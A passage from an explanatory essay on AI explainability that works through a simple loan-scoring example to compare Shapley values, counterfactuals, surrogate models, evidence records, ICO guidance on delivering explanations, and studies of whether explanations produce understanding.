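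Nair and colleagues see two further difficulties for lenders. The boundary between approval and refusal is estimated from data, so a change just large enough to cross it now may not be enough later. Each applicant also has a different nearest point on the boundary, so a lender may struggle to explain to customers why it compared them with different people.

The definition also keeps all the other facts fixed, although in practice they may change too. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a rise in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic future. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes much further and argues that every kind of explanation needs a causal model of the system it explains. He also offers a proof that the true causal model is enough to answer the main questions people ask, but this half of his argument follows largely from his definition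 of a correct answer as one that agrees with that model.

For questions about the score itself, Karimi's demand is easy to meet, at least in the lender's case. Running the model with a changed input shows how the output changes, and the table already contains every such result. But advice to the applicant depends on how people come to earn more or pay off debts, which querying the model can't show.

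### One debt, several figures

The refused applicant might reasonably want to know how much clearing the debt would raise their score. The true answer is 10 points, from 40 to 50. The table shows what an applicant might conclude from each result.

| Procedure | Result for the refusal | What clearing the debt appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | All four scores | 10 points |
| Surrogate, all cases equal | Income −35, debt −15 | 15 points |
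| Surrogate, weight halved per change | Income −33.3, debt −13.3 | 13.3 points |
| Shapley values, 90-point reference | Income −35, debt −15 | 15 points |
| Shapley values, 70-point reference | Income −30, debt 0 | Nothing |
| Counterfactual search | A high income would bring approval | No figure |

All of these results are correct. The Shapley value of −15 is an average over two orders of change, and the debt doesn't lower the score by exactly 15 points in either order. The value is a way of dividing up a gap in scores, and an applicant who reads it as a forecast will be misled. The counterfactual gives the applicant a target but doesn't show that the model penalises debt. A regulator checking whether the model uses debt would learn more from the comparison with the 90-point applicant.

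All the figures also describe the model's score, not how risky people with debts are. Sudjianto and Burakov treat that risk as a separate quantity. In their illustration, applicants who are otherwise alike default 10% of the time, and learning about one applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate for that applicant to 20%. This multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, whatever the lender's model does with the information. An analyst has to know whether they are explaining the score or the risk before choosing a procedure.

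### Whether designing a readable model is an approach

The lender's analyst can read the model directly with little effort because someone else has already done the hard part, building a model that fits in a small table. Langer and colleagues count that work as an ante-hoc approach.

Their own definition might seem to rule this out, since a lender that builds a points table and puts it away unused has neither extracted information nor provided it to anyone. On this view, the approach begins only when an analyst looks up the score in the table.

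This view excludes steps that people often take towards extraction before there is anything to extract. For example, an engineer may add a logging function to a program before its launch to get information out later. Choosing a points table so that loan officers can read it is the same kind of step. A definition that covers "all steps and efforts" should include that choice, because otherwise it would leave out most of the effort and count only reading the table.

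Still, the locked drawer shows that design is never the whole of an approach. Langer and colleagues say that a person can "in principle" take information directly from a readable model, and they add that this may help only people with some expertise. The design gives the lender an explainable system. Someone must then read off the relevant scores and put them in a form the applicant can use. It is best to treat ante-hoc design as the opening part of an approach, much as running LIME is the middle part of one. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for preferring readable models concerns which models people should build, and it doesn't depend on this point.)

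As a result, the same design can count as part of an explainability approach at one lender and not at another. Suppose a second lender adopts an identical table only because it is cheap to run. Its model is just as explainable, but because the lender didn't choose the design to help explain anything, its explainability approach starts only when someone reads the table for an applicant. An auditor may be unable to tell the two lenders apart, since the tables don't show why they were chosen. In practice, the auditor would do better to check what information each lender has read from its table and passed on.

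### Keeping track of each claim

Checking that is easier if the analyst has recorded where every statement came from. In October 2026, Zhong proposed a scheme for this, the General Framework for Generating Explanations (*GFGE*). It breaks an explanation method into operations and gives each operation one of five roles. The table shows how Zhong applies the roles to LIME and to TreeSHAP, a version of the Shapley calculation that uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

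| Role | What belongs in it | LIME | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What the features mean and which changes are possible | Putting features into readable form | Feature meanings and the background population |
| Model | Reading a mechanism the model really uses | Nothing | The structure of the trees |
| Output | Recording the model's scores | The prediction and the scores of altered copies | The prediction |
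| Post-hoc analysis | Any further analysis, such as a fit or a search | Altering the case and fitting the surrogate | Calculating the contributions |
| Aggregation | Selecting and wording recorded claims | Presenting the coefficients | A ranked list, a chart or text |

Roles apply to operations rather than whole methods, so one method can use the same role twice. If the lender's analyst reads a rule from the points table, the operation belongs under "model", but getting the same rule from a surrogate belongs under "post-hoc analysis", because the lender's model may not follow that rule. Designing the table has no role, because the scheme starts from the finished model.

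Every claim also gets an evidence record. For the lender's figure for the debt, the record might look like this:

- **Claim:** the debt accounts for 15 points of the 50-point gap.
- **Source and operation:** the lender's model, through a Shapley calculation.
- **Earlier records used:** the scores 90, 70, 50 and 40.
- **Scope:** this applicant, compared with the 90-point reference.
- **Assumption:** a high income and no debt is a suitable comparison.
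- **Limitation:** the figure is not the number of points the applicant would gain by clearing the debt.

The letter's writer may select and reword recorded claims but may not add new ones. For example, the writer could not promise the applicant 15 points for clearing the debt, because no record supports that claim. An analyst may also have documented a counterfactual search perfectly and still have no evidence that the applicant could earn more. If the applicant asked how to get a loan, Zhong's scheme would mark that part of the answer as unresolved.

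The scheme cannot establish that a recorded claim is true. Suppose the analyst copies the score of 50 as 60. The Shapley values become −30 for income and −20 for debt, which still add up to −50, and every field of the record is complete. The record does make the mistake easier to find, since anyone who can run the model can check the four scores. Zhong says that fitting a method into the framework does not show that its explanations have fidelity, or that anyone will understand or benefit from them.

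Little evidence yet shows that different people would use the scheme the same way. Zhong alone did the coding, and the closest comparison with other frameworks covers three methods that Zhong picked for their variety. The paper proposes a better test, in which at least two people independently code unfamiliar methods under fixed rules and report how often they disagree.

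## Delivery: fitting the information to the addressee

The analyst's records may be correct and complete, but the refused applicant has not seen them and probably doesn't know what a Shapley value is. Someone at the lender has to decide what to tell the applicant, word it, choose the format and timing, and answer follow-up questions.

Before that, they have to decide whether to explain the score or the refusal. Low income and debt together lowered the score to 40. But this lender refuses everyone with a low income and lends to everyone with a high one, so the debt changed the score without changing the decision. An applicant who reads that the lender refused the loan "because of your low income and your debt" might spend a year paying off the debt and then be refused again.

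### Kinds of information and the questions they answer

Computer scientists often sort explanatory information by its format or by the technique that produced it. Langer and colleagues point out that philosophers and psychologists usually sort it by what it appeals to, such as causes or hypothetical cases. The table uses the refusal to illustrate six of the kinds they list.

| Kind | Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
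|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought this about? | A low income put the score below 65 |
| Contrastive | Why this outcome and not another? | Applicants with the same debt who got a loan had a high income |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the facts had been different? | With a high income, the applicant would have scored 70 and got the loan |
| Mechanistic | How did the system arrive at this? | The program looked up the score for a low income and a debt, found 40, and compared it with 65 |
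| Statistical | Which facts make the outcome more or less likely? | All low-income applicants get a refusal and no others do, so the debt adds nothing once the income is known |
| Teleological | What is it for? | The pass mark limits the lender's losses from unpaid loans |

The mechanistic answer is accurate but nearly useless to the applicant, because the program only looks up a number. The teleological answer isn't in the model, so someone at the lender has to supply it.

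Format is a separate choice. Langer and colleagues distinguish text, which ranges from plain sentences to source code, from multimedia such as graphics, heat maps and animations. A counterfactual could be a sentence in a letter or a switch on a web page that changes the income and shows the new decision. Some formats suit some questions better. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* cites a review in which charts and text were the most common elements, but tables were particularly effective for filtering and comparing. For example, a developer can see at a glance in the table of the lender's four scores that a debt lowers a high earner's score by more points than a low earner's.

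### One result, three deliveries

The developer wanted to know whether 40 is a sensible score. The analyst can send the four scores, the formula with its 10-point interaction, and the number of training cases for each cell of the table. The developer can then check whether the smaller penalty for low earners' debts is based on enough data. This information doesn't cover whether the lender has the applicant's income right, what the refusal means for the applicant, or where the applicant can complain.

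The applicant might get this letter:

> We refused your application because our records show a low income. You would have qualified with a high income, even with your current debt. Paying off the debt would not have changed our decision. If our record of your income is wrong, you can call us and a member of staff will review your case.

The letter leaves out the score, the pass mark, the interaction and the Shapley values. Most applicants won't miss them. But an applicant who plans to apply to another lender might want to know that the debt lowered the score. The letter also doesn't help anyone judge whether income is a fair test.

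The regulator needs to know how the lender treats all applicants. The lender would send the full table, point out that income alone determines every decision, and attach the analyst's evidence records so that the regulator can check the claims. It would also have to compare refusal rates for legally protected groups, which requires data about the applicants as well as the model. The lender would leave out advice to the refused applicant and need not explain how training produced the interaction.

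### What the addressee is missing

Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a formal account of when someone needs an explanation, which Drechsler had published with Fey and Fränzle in 2022. An addressee A has a model Mₐ of how the system behaves and beliefs Bₐ about the present situation. A observes something, T, that the model and the beliefs together cannot account for. The explainer then supplies information X such that

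Mₐ, Bₐ + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that T follows from what stands to its left.

Suppose an applicant has seen the lender's points table and knows the pass mark. Their income is high only if the lender counts their freelance earnings, and they don't know whether it did. Once they learn that it didn't, the refusal follows from what they know. If they had assumed that the lender counted those earnings, they would have expected 70 points and a loan, so X would have to overwrite a belief. In that case, Dominik and Drechsler write ⊕ instead of + and call X a counterfactual explanation, though Wachter and colleagues use the term differently. On this account, a sentence that explains the refusal to one applicant does not explain it to another who already had that information.

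In their case study, a short program running on a simulated processor multiplies two numbers and stores the result at a memory address the caller chooses. It works for addresses 0, 12 and 24 but fails for 34. The explanation is that the program uses an instruction that needs an address divisible by four, and 34 is not. Dominik and Drechsler add that 24 worked because it is divisible by four, and they advise the developer to allow only addresses that are.

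The first part of that explanation is a general rule about the processor, so it corrects the developer's model of the system. The formula does not represent such corrections separately, because it adds X to the beliefs and leaves the model unchanged. This matters to the lender because few applicants have seen the points table, and they are more likely to be confused by a wrong idea of how lending works than by a missing fact about their own case.

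The formula also requires only that T follow logically, so a 300-page file from which the refusal follows would satisfy it even if no applicant could finish reading it. The account helps identify what information a person lacks, but it can't show whether a particular letter will convey it.

### Knowledge, goals and time

Technical detail can help an expert developer but confuse a novice, according to Langer and colleagues. But experts don't always want more detail than novices. A new user learning a system may welcome detail that would annoy an expert trying to finish a task.

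People's goals affect what they take from the same information. A regulator concerned with fairness will search the points table for signs of bias, while a developer concerned with accuracy will search it for scores to improve. Langer and colleagues report an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which people rated information about purposes as more useful when they had to name the function of something, and information about mechanisms as more useful when they had to name the cause of an event. These ratings are better evidence of what people want than of what helps them understand.

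Other studies found that people prefer explanations that mention fewer causes. That preference does no harm here because low income alone determined the decision. If a lender's decision depended on three facts together, applicants might like a letter that named only one, but that letter would mislead them.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* borrows a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues, between functional and structural understanding, that helps in deciding how much to tell someone. A person with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, and a person with a structural understanding knows about the circuit. The letter gives the applicant a functional understanding of the refusal, which is enough for deciding whether to reapply under the same rules. It would not be enough if the lender lowered its pass mark to 45. Clearing the debt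 would then give the applicant 50 points, enough for a loan, but only someone who knew the scores could work that out.

Stress, a heavy workload and time pressure can all reduce how much a reader takes in. Langer and colleagues think it plausible that neither novices nor experts benefit from too much detail when they are in a hurry. They also warn that laboratory results about stress may not carry over to real use, so a lender could usefully test its letter on applicants at a busy counter as well as on volunteers in a quiet room.

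### Follow-up questions

Whoever writes the letter can answer only the questions they expect. Interactive approaches let the reader ask for more detail, another aspect of the decision or a different format. In 2021, Langer and colleagues called fully interactive approaches rare, and in 2025 *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* still described static explanations as predominant. Designers who provide interaction most often let people ask for clarification or simulate a changed case.

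The refused applicant might first ask what counts as a low income, which a loan officer can answer from the lender's rules. If the applicant asks what the decision would have been without the debt, and nobody has recorded the answer, someone has to run the model again. If the applicant asks why the lender uses income at all, the loan officer has to ask the people who chose to use it. Delivery can therefore require more extraction from the model, or asking people for information the model doesn't contain.

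The applicant may also dispute the answer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats explaining as a two-way process in which people can contest an explanation as well as request one. An applicant who shows that the lender recorded the wrong income has given the lender new information, and the lender should decide again.

### The UK regulator's guidance

In May 2020, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute published practical guidance for organisations on explaining decisions made with AI, according to Hackston's *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’ guidance* (2021). The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* divides "selecting, extracting and delivering explanations" into six tasks. An organisation decides which explanations its audience needs, prepares its data, builds a system from which it can extract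 the information, translates the results into reasons, trains its staff, and works out how to present the explanation.

Some selection thus comes before extraction. This is sensible, because a lender that never recorded which months its income data covered can't include them in a letter later. The ICO's *Task 3* says that extracting and delivering have both technical and non-technical components. The technical ones it lists mostly concern extraction tools, and the non-technical one is how to convey the results.

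The ICO's *Task 6* recommends presenting explanations in layers, with the most relevant information first and the rest within easy reach. Our lender's letter could be the first layer, with a link to the points table. The ICO also wants people to be able to discuss a decision with a competent person. It advises organisations to explain before a decision how they make such decisions, and afterwards why this one came out as it did. Loans can be an exception because some lenders can tell people in advance which factors will matter. Our lender could publish its whole table, and people with low incomes could then save themselves the trouble of applying.

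Lenders may have reasons not to do that. The ICO notes that giving each audience different information avoids overloading customers and helps an organisation protect its intellectual property and keep people from gaming the system. The last two benefits go mainly to the lender. An applicant can't tell from a short letter whether the lender kept it short to help them or to protect itself, which is a good argument for the second layer.

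A newer draft is more demanding about decisions that involve no meaningful human judgement. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the example of a loan lists what a person might need in order to challenge the decision: which data the lender processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. By that standard the letter above falls short. It gives no period for the income data, and it doesn't tell the applicant that the debt lowered the score. The draft may still change, and the ICO was calling its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November. (The EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in 2025 that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of automated credit scoring, according to Chambers.)

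### People in between

A regulator may never examine the lender's model directly. A developer or another expert can study it, with or without technical tools, and explain it to the regulator. Langer and colleagues call this a hybrid human-system approach and point out that it places one explanation process inside another. The developer must first be an addressee who receives information and understands the model before acting as the explainer for the regulator.

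The inner process can fail without anyone in the outer one noticing. Suppose the developer misreads the debt's Shapley value as a forecast and tells the regulator that clearing the debt would add 15 points, when it would add only 10. The regulator would understand the claim but be misinformed, so finding the error would require testing the developer's understanding as well as the regulator's. The developer may also want the model to pass the inspection, which is a reason to give the regulator the underlying records as well as the explanation.

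Sometimes the information reaches only the intermediary. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* suggests that people facing a very complex model may prefer to let an expert, such as a doctor, judge whether its reasoning is sound. The patient then receives the doctor's judgement and perhaps none of the reasoning. The patient may prefer this, but has to trust the doctor without understanding the system.

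Intermediaries also decide on content. The ICO's *Task 4* recommends that staff who use a model's output check which of the model's correlations make sense for the person concerned. In its example, a model rejects a job candidate who spent several years caring for family full-time, because it links long unemployment with poor performance. A reviewer then has to consider how much that link should count in this case.

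This is good advice for making decisions but riskier for explaining them. The ICO wants staff to pick out the associations that they think reasonably explain the outcome. If a loan officer weighs and decides the case, the officer's reasons are part of the explanation. If the officer merely passes on the score, a list of reasonable-sounding factors could leave out the one that led to the rejection, which a regulator would most want to see. The ICO does ask elsewhere for accurate accounts of the model's logic, so a lender that followed all of its advice would have to report that factor too.

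### Whether delivery is only interface design

One could argue that delivery isn't part of explainability. Banks need much the same skills to write letters about fees and opening hours, and the ICO itself suggests drawing on user-experience and interface designers. A researcher comparing how accurately LIME and another technique describe a model has good reason to ignore the letters. One proposal would even separate the two halves by calling extraction "interpretability" and communication "explanation".

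The objection is right about some of the work. The colour of a chart usually doesn't change what the lender claims about its model, and a researcher can study LIME's fidelity without considering colour. But wording can change the claim. A designer who knows nothing about Shapley values could easily misstate the debt's share of the gap as a promise of extra points while trying to make the letter friendlier.

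The lender also needs to consider the applicant during extraction. The analyst's choice of reference applicant determined whether any of the gap was attributed to the debt, and a suitable choice depends partly on what the addressee wants to know. Interface design is therefore better seen as one of the skills an explainability approach needs. Even type size can matter, because an applicant with poor sight who can't read the letter gets no usable information about the refusal.

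## Whether an explanation must be accurate and understood

Suppose the lender falsely tells the refused applicant that paying off the debt would bring approval, or sends a correct explanation that no applicant can understand. Either way, the lender has tried to explain the refusal and failed. Whether it has a bad explainability approach or none at all depends on the definition. If the lender had promised its customers an explainability approach, the definition would also determine whether it had kept that promise.

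### Four possible conditions

The most lenient condition requires only that someone takes the steps in order to inform someone about the system. A second condition, from Leue and colleagues' first definition of an explanation, is that the information must contribute to the addressee's understanding. Köhl and colleagues set a third, that the information must make any representative member of the group understand. The strictest condition, from a revised definition that Leue and colleagues call Proposition 1.1, is that the information must be provably correct and measurably contribute to a representative's understanding.

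The last three conditions come from definitions of an explanation. Testing them on approaches means assuming that something counts as an explainability approach only if it delivers an explanation in the relevant sense.

| What the lender sends | Aim | Contribution | Understanding by any representative | Proof and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest letter that wrongly promises approval once the debt is gone | Counts | Counts only if something else in it helps | Fails | Fails |
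| The correct formula, in notation no applicant can read | Counts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A correct letter that most applicants understand | Counts | Counts | Depends on who is representative | Counts only with a proof and a test |
| A simplified formula that gets every decision right but some scores wrong | Counts | Counts | Counts, for the decisions | Fails |
| A letter meant to mislead | Fails | Counts only if it helps by accident | Fails | Fails |

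The aim condition allows both failures described above but excludes deliberate deception. Speith and colleagues warn that an explainer whose interests conflict with the addressee's may have a reason to create a false sense of understanding. But outsiders can't observe aims, so an auditor who finds the false promise in the letter may not be able to tell whether the lender made a mistake or lied.

The contribution condition allows for explanations that help only partly, as most do. But it sets no minimum for how much an explanation must help, so a letter could qualify by teaching the applicant one minor fact while misleading them about everything else.

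Requiring actual understanding rules out letters that merely reassure people. Bohlender and Köhl, who use the same condition in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, say it is not enough for people to think they understand. They also warn against inferring understanding from success, since an engineer who is given a fix for a bug may repair the program without understanding what was wrong. The drawback of this condition is that a letter fails if even one representative applicant doesn't understand it, unless the lender then declares that applicant unrepresentative. The condition is therefore useful only if someone decides beforehand what a representative applicant knows.

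Leue and colleagues support their strict definition with the example of an emergency driver who approaches a junction he can't see clearly and asks a traffic system how to cross it safely. He needs correct information because a wrong explanation could be dangerous, but it could still be an explanation. Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation doesn't have to be correct or measurably helpful. They say they included both requirements because explanations based on false information are undesirable.

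Their standard of proof is also very high, since the explanation must follow from provably correct models of both the system and its context. They accept that a completely correct model of a context is hard to get. The lender can prove what its points table contains, but it can hardly prove that its records describe the applicant correctly. It is also unclear whether "measurably" means that someone must already have measured how much the explanation helps. If so, a newly designed letter would not count as an explanation until tests had shown that it helps.

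### Simplifications that are not strictly true

One of the surrogates for the lender's model was the formula 90 − 35L − 15D, where L stands for a low income and D for a debt. It is wrong about two of the four scores:

| Applicant | Model's score | Formula's score | Decision by both, at a pass mark of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no debt | 90 | 90 | Loan |
| High income, debt | 70 | 75 | Loan |
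| Low income, no debt | 50 | 55 | Refusal |
| Low income, debt | 40 | 40 | Refusal |

Anyone who learns the formula can predict every decision, so it seems to explain something. But if the lender raised its pass mark to 72, the formula would predict a loan for the high earner with a debt, whereas the model would reject the application.

Whether the formula is accurate depends on what the lender claims for it. The lender would be wrong to say that it gives the scores, but could truthfully say that it gives the right decision at the current pass mark, and could prove this by checking four cases. An accuracy condition should therefore apply to the claim together with its stated limits. That would admit useful simplifications and exclude the same formula when someone presents it as the model itself.

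The reader also has to know the explanation's limits. Bohlender and Köhl point out that a map may show streets in red or blue without the colour meaning anything. This is harmless unless a reader thinks the blue streets differ from the red ones.

### Whether the information comes from the model

A letter can be true and still carry no information about the model. Everyone this lender refuses has a low income, so a clerk who had never seen the points table could write "your income was too low" to each of them and always be right. On Bohlender and Köhl's account, a road map carries information about the streets because if the streets had been different, the map would have been too. The clerk's letter, by contrast, would stay the same even if the lender began refusing people for their debts.

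Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence in image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model's output. In the first test, they replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

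Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the model. Some other methods gave mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values in their maps lost its relation to the original almost at once, but the shape of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomised, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

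Later work made the failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. So a failure is a good reason to investigate a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps are like the clerk's letter. Passing also proves little, because a map could change with the weights and still describe them wrongly.

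### Understanding as a set of abilities

If explanations have to produce understanding, researchers need a way to tell whether a person understands. Speith and colleagues propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six groups. The table lists them roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Ability | Example at the lender | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
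| Recognising | Seeing that 40 is a score and not a rank | Most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | Judging whether the refusal was reasonable | People choose between equally accurate classifiers that work in different ways |
| Predicting | Saying what score another applicant would get | People predict a model's output for new cases |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would bring approval | People say which values must change to alter a decision tree's output |
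| Explaining | Describing how income and debt produced the 40 points | People work out why a classifier failed |
| Designing | Specifying a points table that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness | Speith and colleagues know of no such study |

Some people have a more demanding ability without a less demanding one. For example, a developer may be able to explain a score without knowing enough about lending to judge whether it was appropriate. Not every approach should aim for the most demanding abilities. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment needs to assess one decision, while an auditor needs to assess the overall pattern of decisions and predict whether it will continue. If the pattern is unfair, a developer needs to intervene.

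This account has the advantage that researchers can observe what people can do. But an applicant might understand the refusal and lack the words to explain it. Another might repeat the letter without understanding it, or guess a decision correctly, which is easy when there are only two options. Speith and colleagues reply that someone who parrots or guesses hasn't explained or predicted anything. Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict the decisions in a range of changed cases. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding, and they offer the account as a useful research tool, not as a definition.

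Speith and Langer discuss a critic, Krishnan, who would stop trying to define understanding and look directly at whether people get what they want from a system, such as fair treatment. But they say measuring understanding is still useful in practice, because a test of outcomes may show that an approach failed without showing why.

### Measuring the information, the understanding and the goal

For the three kinds of test that Speith and Langer distinguish, the lender could use these measures:

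- **The information:** An analyst compares the explanation with the model case by case to measure its fidelity. Fidelity differs from completeness, so a letter that mentions only the low income can be faithful and still leave out the debt's effect on the score.
- **The understanding:** Applicants read the letter and then predict the decision in new cases. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists another measure, the difference between how important each feature was to the model and how important the reader thinks it was.
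- **The goal:** If the lender wants its loan officers to catch bad recommendations, it counts how many they catch.

Readers may draw the wrong conclusions from an accurate explanation. Even if they understand it, they may not be able to act on it. For example, a loan applicant can understand that approval requires a high income but have no way of earning one.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the correctness of an explanation affects people's understanding of an AI. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, but random peaks and valleys of similar size made this stretch hard to find. A heat map showed participants where to look. It highlighted exactly the right stretch for one group, but the researchers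 shifted the highlighting for the other three groups so that it was only partly right. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback and described the rule they thought it used.

| Share of the highlighting that was right | Average share of predictions correct | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
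| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have given 50%. People did much worse with the 70% map than with the perfect one, so accuracy clearly mattered. The comparison between the perfect map and the 85% map was inconclusive, and lowering the accuracy from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference.

Even the perfect map helped only some people. Of the 51 who used it, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Nine of those 23 then described the wrong rule and two described none, so people can predict decisions without being able to explain them. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. People's own reports of whether they understood the AI were unreliable. In the group with the 55% map, which did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood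 how the AI worked.

These results are a problem for both stricter definitions. If the participants were representative of their group, the perfect map did not explain the AI's decisions to that group, because many participants could not predict the decisions. Proposition 1.1 excludes the 85% map because it was partly wrong, although slightly more people named the rule after using it than after using the perfect one. The task was artificial, however, and because every group had a map, Baer and colleagues can't say whether the worst maps misled people or were merely useless.

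*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, suggests that the kind of information matters too. Participants who received counterfactual explanations understood the information about the AI less well than those who received no explanation. They also understood their explanations less well than participants who saw explanations based on the applicant's features. Six participants nevertheless found the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. The lender's letter relies on a counterfactual, so the lender would be wise to test whether applicants understand it.

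### Whether understanding improves decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether understanding a model helps people use it well, in preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. The models were functionally identical and differed only in how many input features they had and whether people could see their workings. As expected, people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they were no more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Similarly, a loan officer might predict every score in the lender's table and still fail to notice an absurd one.

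*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people made decisions with or without help from an AI. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations outperformed people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary), but they outperformed people who had only the predictions by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people with only the predictions.

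Even that small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of saliency map studies, likewise found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

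Haag's results show that explanations add little, on average, to the quality of decisions people make with an AI's help. They don't show that explanations fail to improve understanding, because Haag left out studies in which people had to predict a model's output. The results are relevant to a lender that wants its loan officers to make better decisions, but much less relevant to whether an applicant can use an explanation to challenge a refusal.

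### A bad approach or none

Research on how often explainability approaches produce understanding would make little sense if only successful approaches counted as approaches, because the answer would always be 100%. The feedback step in Langer and colleagues' model would also have nothing to correct.

It is therefore better to define an explainability approach by its aim and use accuracy and understanding as standards for judging it. "Explanation" can keep a stricter meaning, since we can naturally say that the lender tried to explain the refusal and failed. The approaches that produced the false promise about the debt and the unreadable formula then both count as bad explainability approaches.

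Besides the aim, Langer and colleagues' definition requires steps that get information out of the system. The clerk who sends everyone the same letter takes no such step, so the clerk has no explainability approach, even with good intentions. An analyst who reads the points table but copies a number wrongly does take such a step, so the analyst has an approach, though a bad one. Guided Backpropagation is harder to classify because researchers disagree about how much its maps depend on what the network has learned.

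Under this definition, a lender that tries to explain its decisions has an explainability approach even if applicants don't understand the explanations. A regulator who wants applicants to understand their refusals should therefore require more. For example, the lender could have to test a sample of applicants and show that they can say what would have changed the decision.

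## Cases where it is unclear whether the definition applies

A lender that works out why its model rejected an application and tells the applicant in a letter clearly has an explainability approach. The activities in the table are harder to classify. Each gives someone or something information about an AI system, but it may be unclear whether anyone extracted that information from the system or gave it to a suitable recipient.

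| Activity | What comes out | From where | For whom | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing source code or weights | A copy of the program or its parameters | The system's files | Anyone who downloads them | Files, usually without help in reading them |
| Documenting training data and tests | Descriptions of data, test results | The developer's records and runs of the model | Customers and regulators | A written document |
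| Showing a language model's own account of an answer | Text about how it reached the answer | The model's output | Users | Plain language |
| Tracing computations inside a network | The internal steps behind an output | The network's internal activity, often through a stand-in | Mostly the researchers themselves | Diagrams and papers |
| Turning internal activity into words | A short text | One layer of the network | Researchers and auditors | Plain language, written by a machine |
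| Passing explanations to another program | Any of the above | Any of the above | No person directly | Whatever the program can process |

### Publishing source code or weights

If our lender published its program, applicants would see the points table and the pass mark, which are enough to explain a refusal to anyone who can read a small table. Publishing the program would count as an explainability approach if the lender did so to explain refusals.

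The parameters of a large neural network, also called its weights, are different because hardly anyone can use the raw numbers to understand an output. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. It counts a network's parameters among the facts that need describing. By this definition, a company that publishes only the weights has not provided an explanation.

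One could object that developers are addressees too, and that Langer and colleagues count source code as a format for explanatory information. Code can explain some things to a developer, such as whether a chatbot filters its answers before users see them. With access to a model's weights, experts can also run analyses they couldn't run from outside. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, released tools that turn the internal activity of several openly available models into text.

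But someone has to run those tools. If a company releases weights so that outside researchers can study its model, the release is the first step of an approach that others have to complete, like choosing a readable design. If the company releases them only so that customers can run the model, the release isn't part of an explainability approach, even if a researcher later uses the weights for one.

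### Documents about training data and tests

A developer might publish a document describing where a model's training data came from and how the model performed in tests. This is explanatory information, since it is about the system and should help people understand it, but it is unclear whether anyone extracted it from the system.

Someone produced the test results by running the model on chosen inputs and recording the outputs, which is also how LIME gets its data. Some results are more informative than others. The newsgroup classifier's high overall accuracy did not reveal that it relied on irrelevant words. A regulator could learn more about how our lender's model behaves from its refusal rates by income. If the lender ran and reported such tests to help the regulator understand the model, it would have an explainability approach.

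The description of the training data falls outside the definition because it comes from the developer's records and could be written before the model is trained. A good argument for including it anyway is that training data sometimes explains a model's behaviour better than anything else does. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the US company Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Those examples would be a good answer to a user who asked why the model had replied in Russian.

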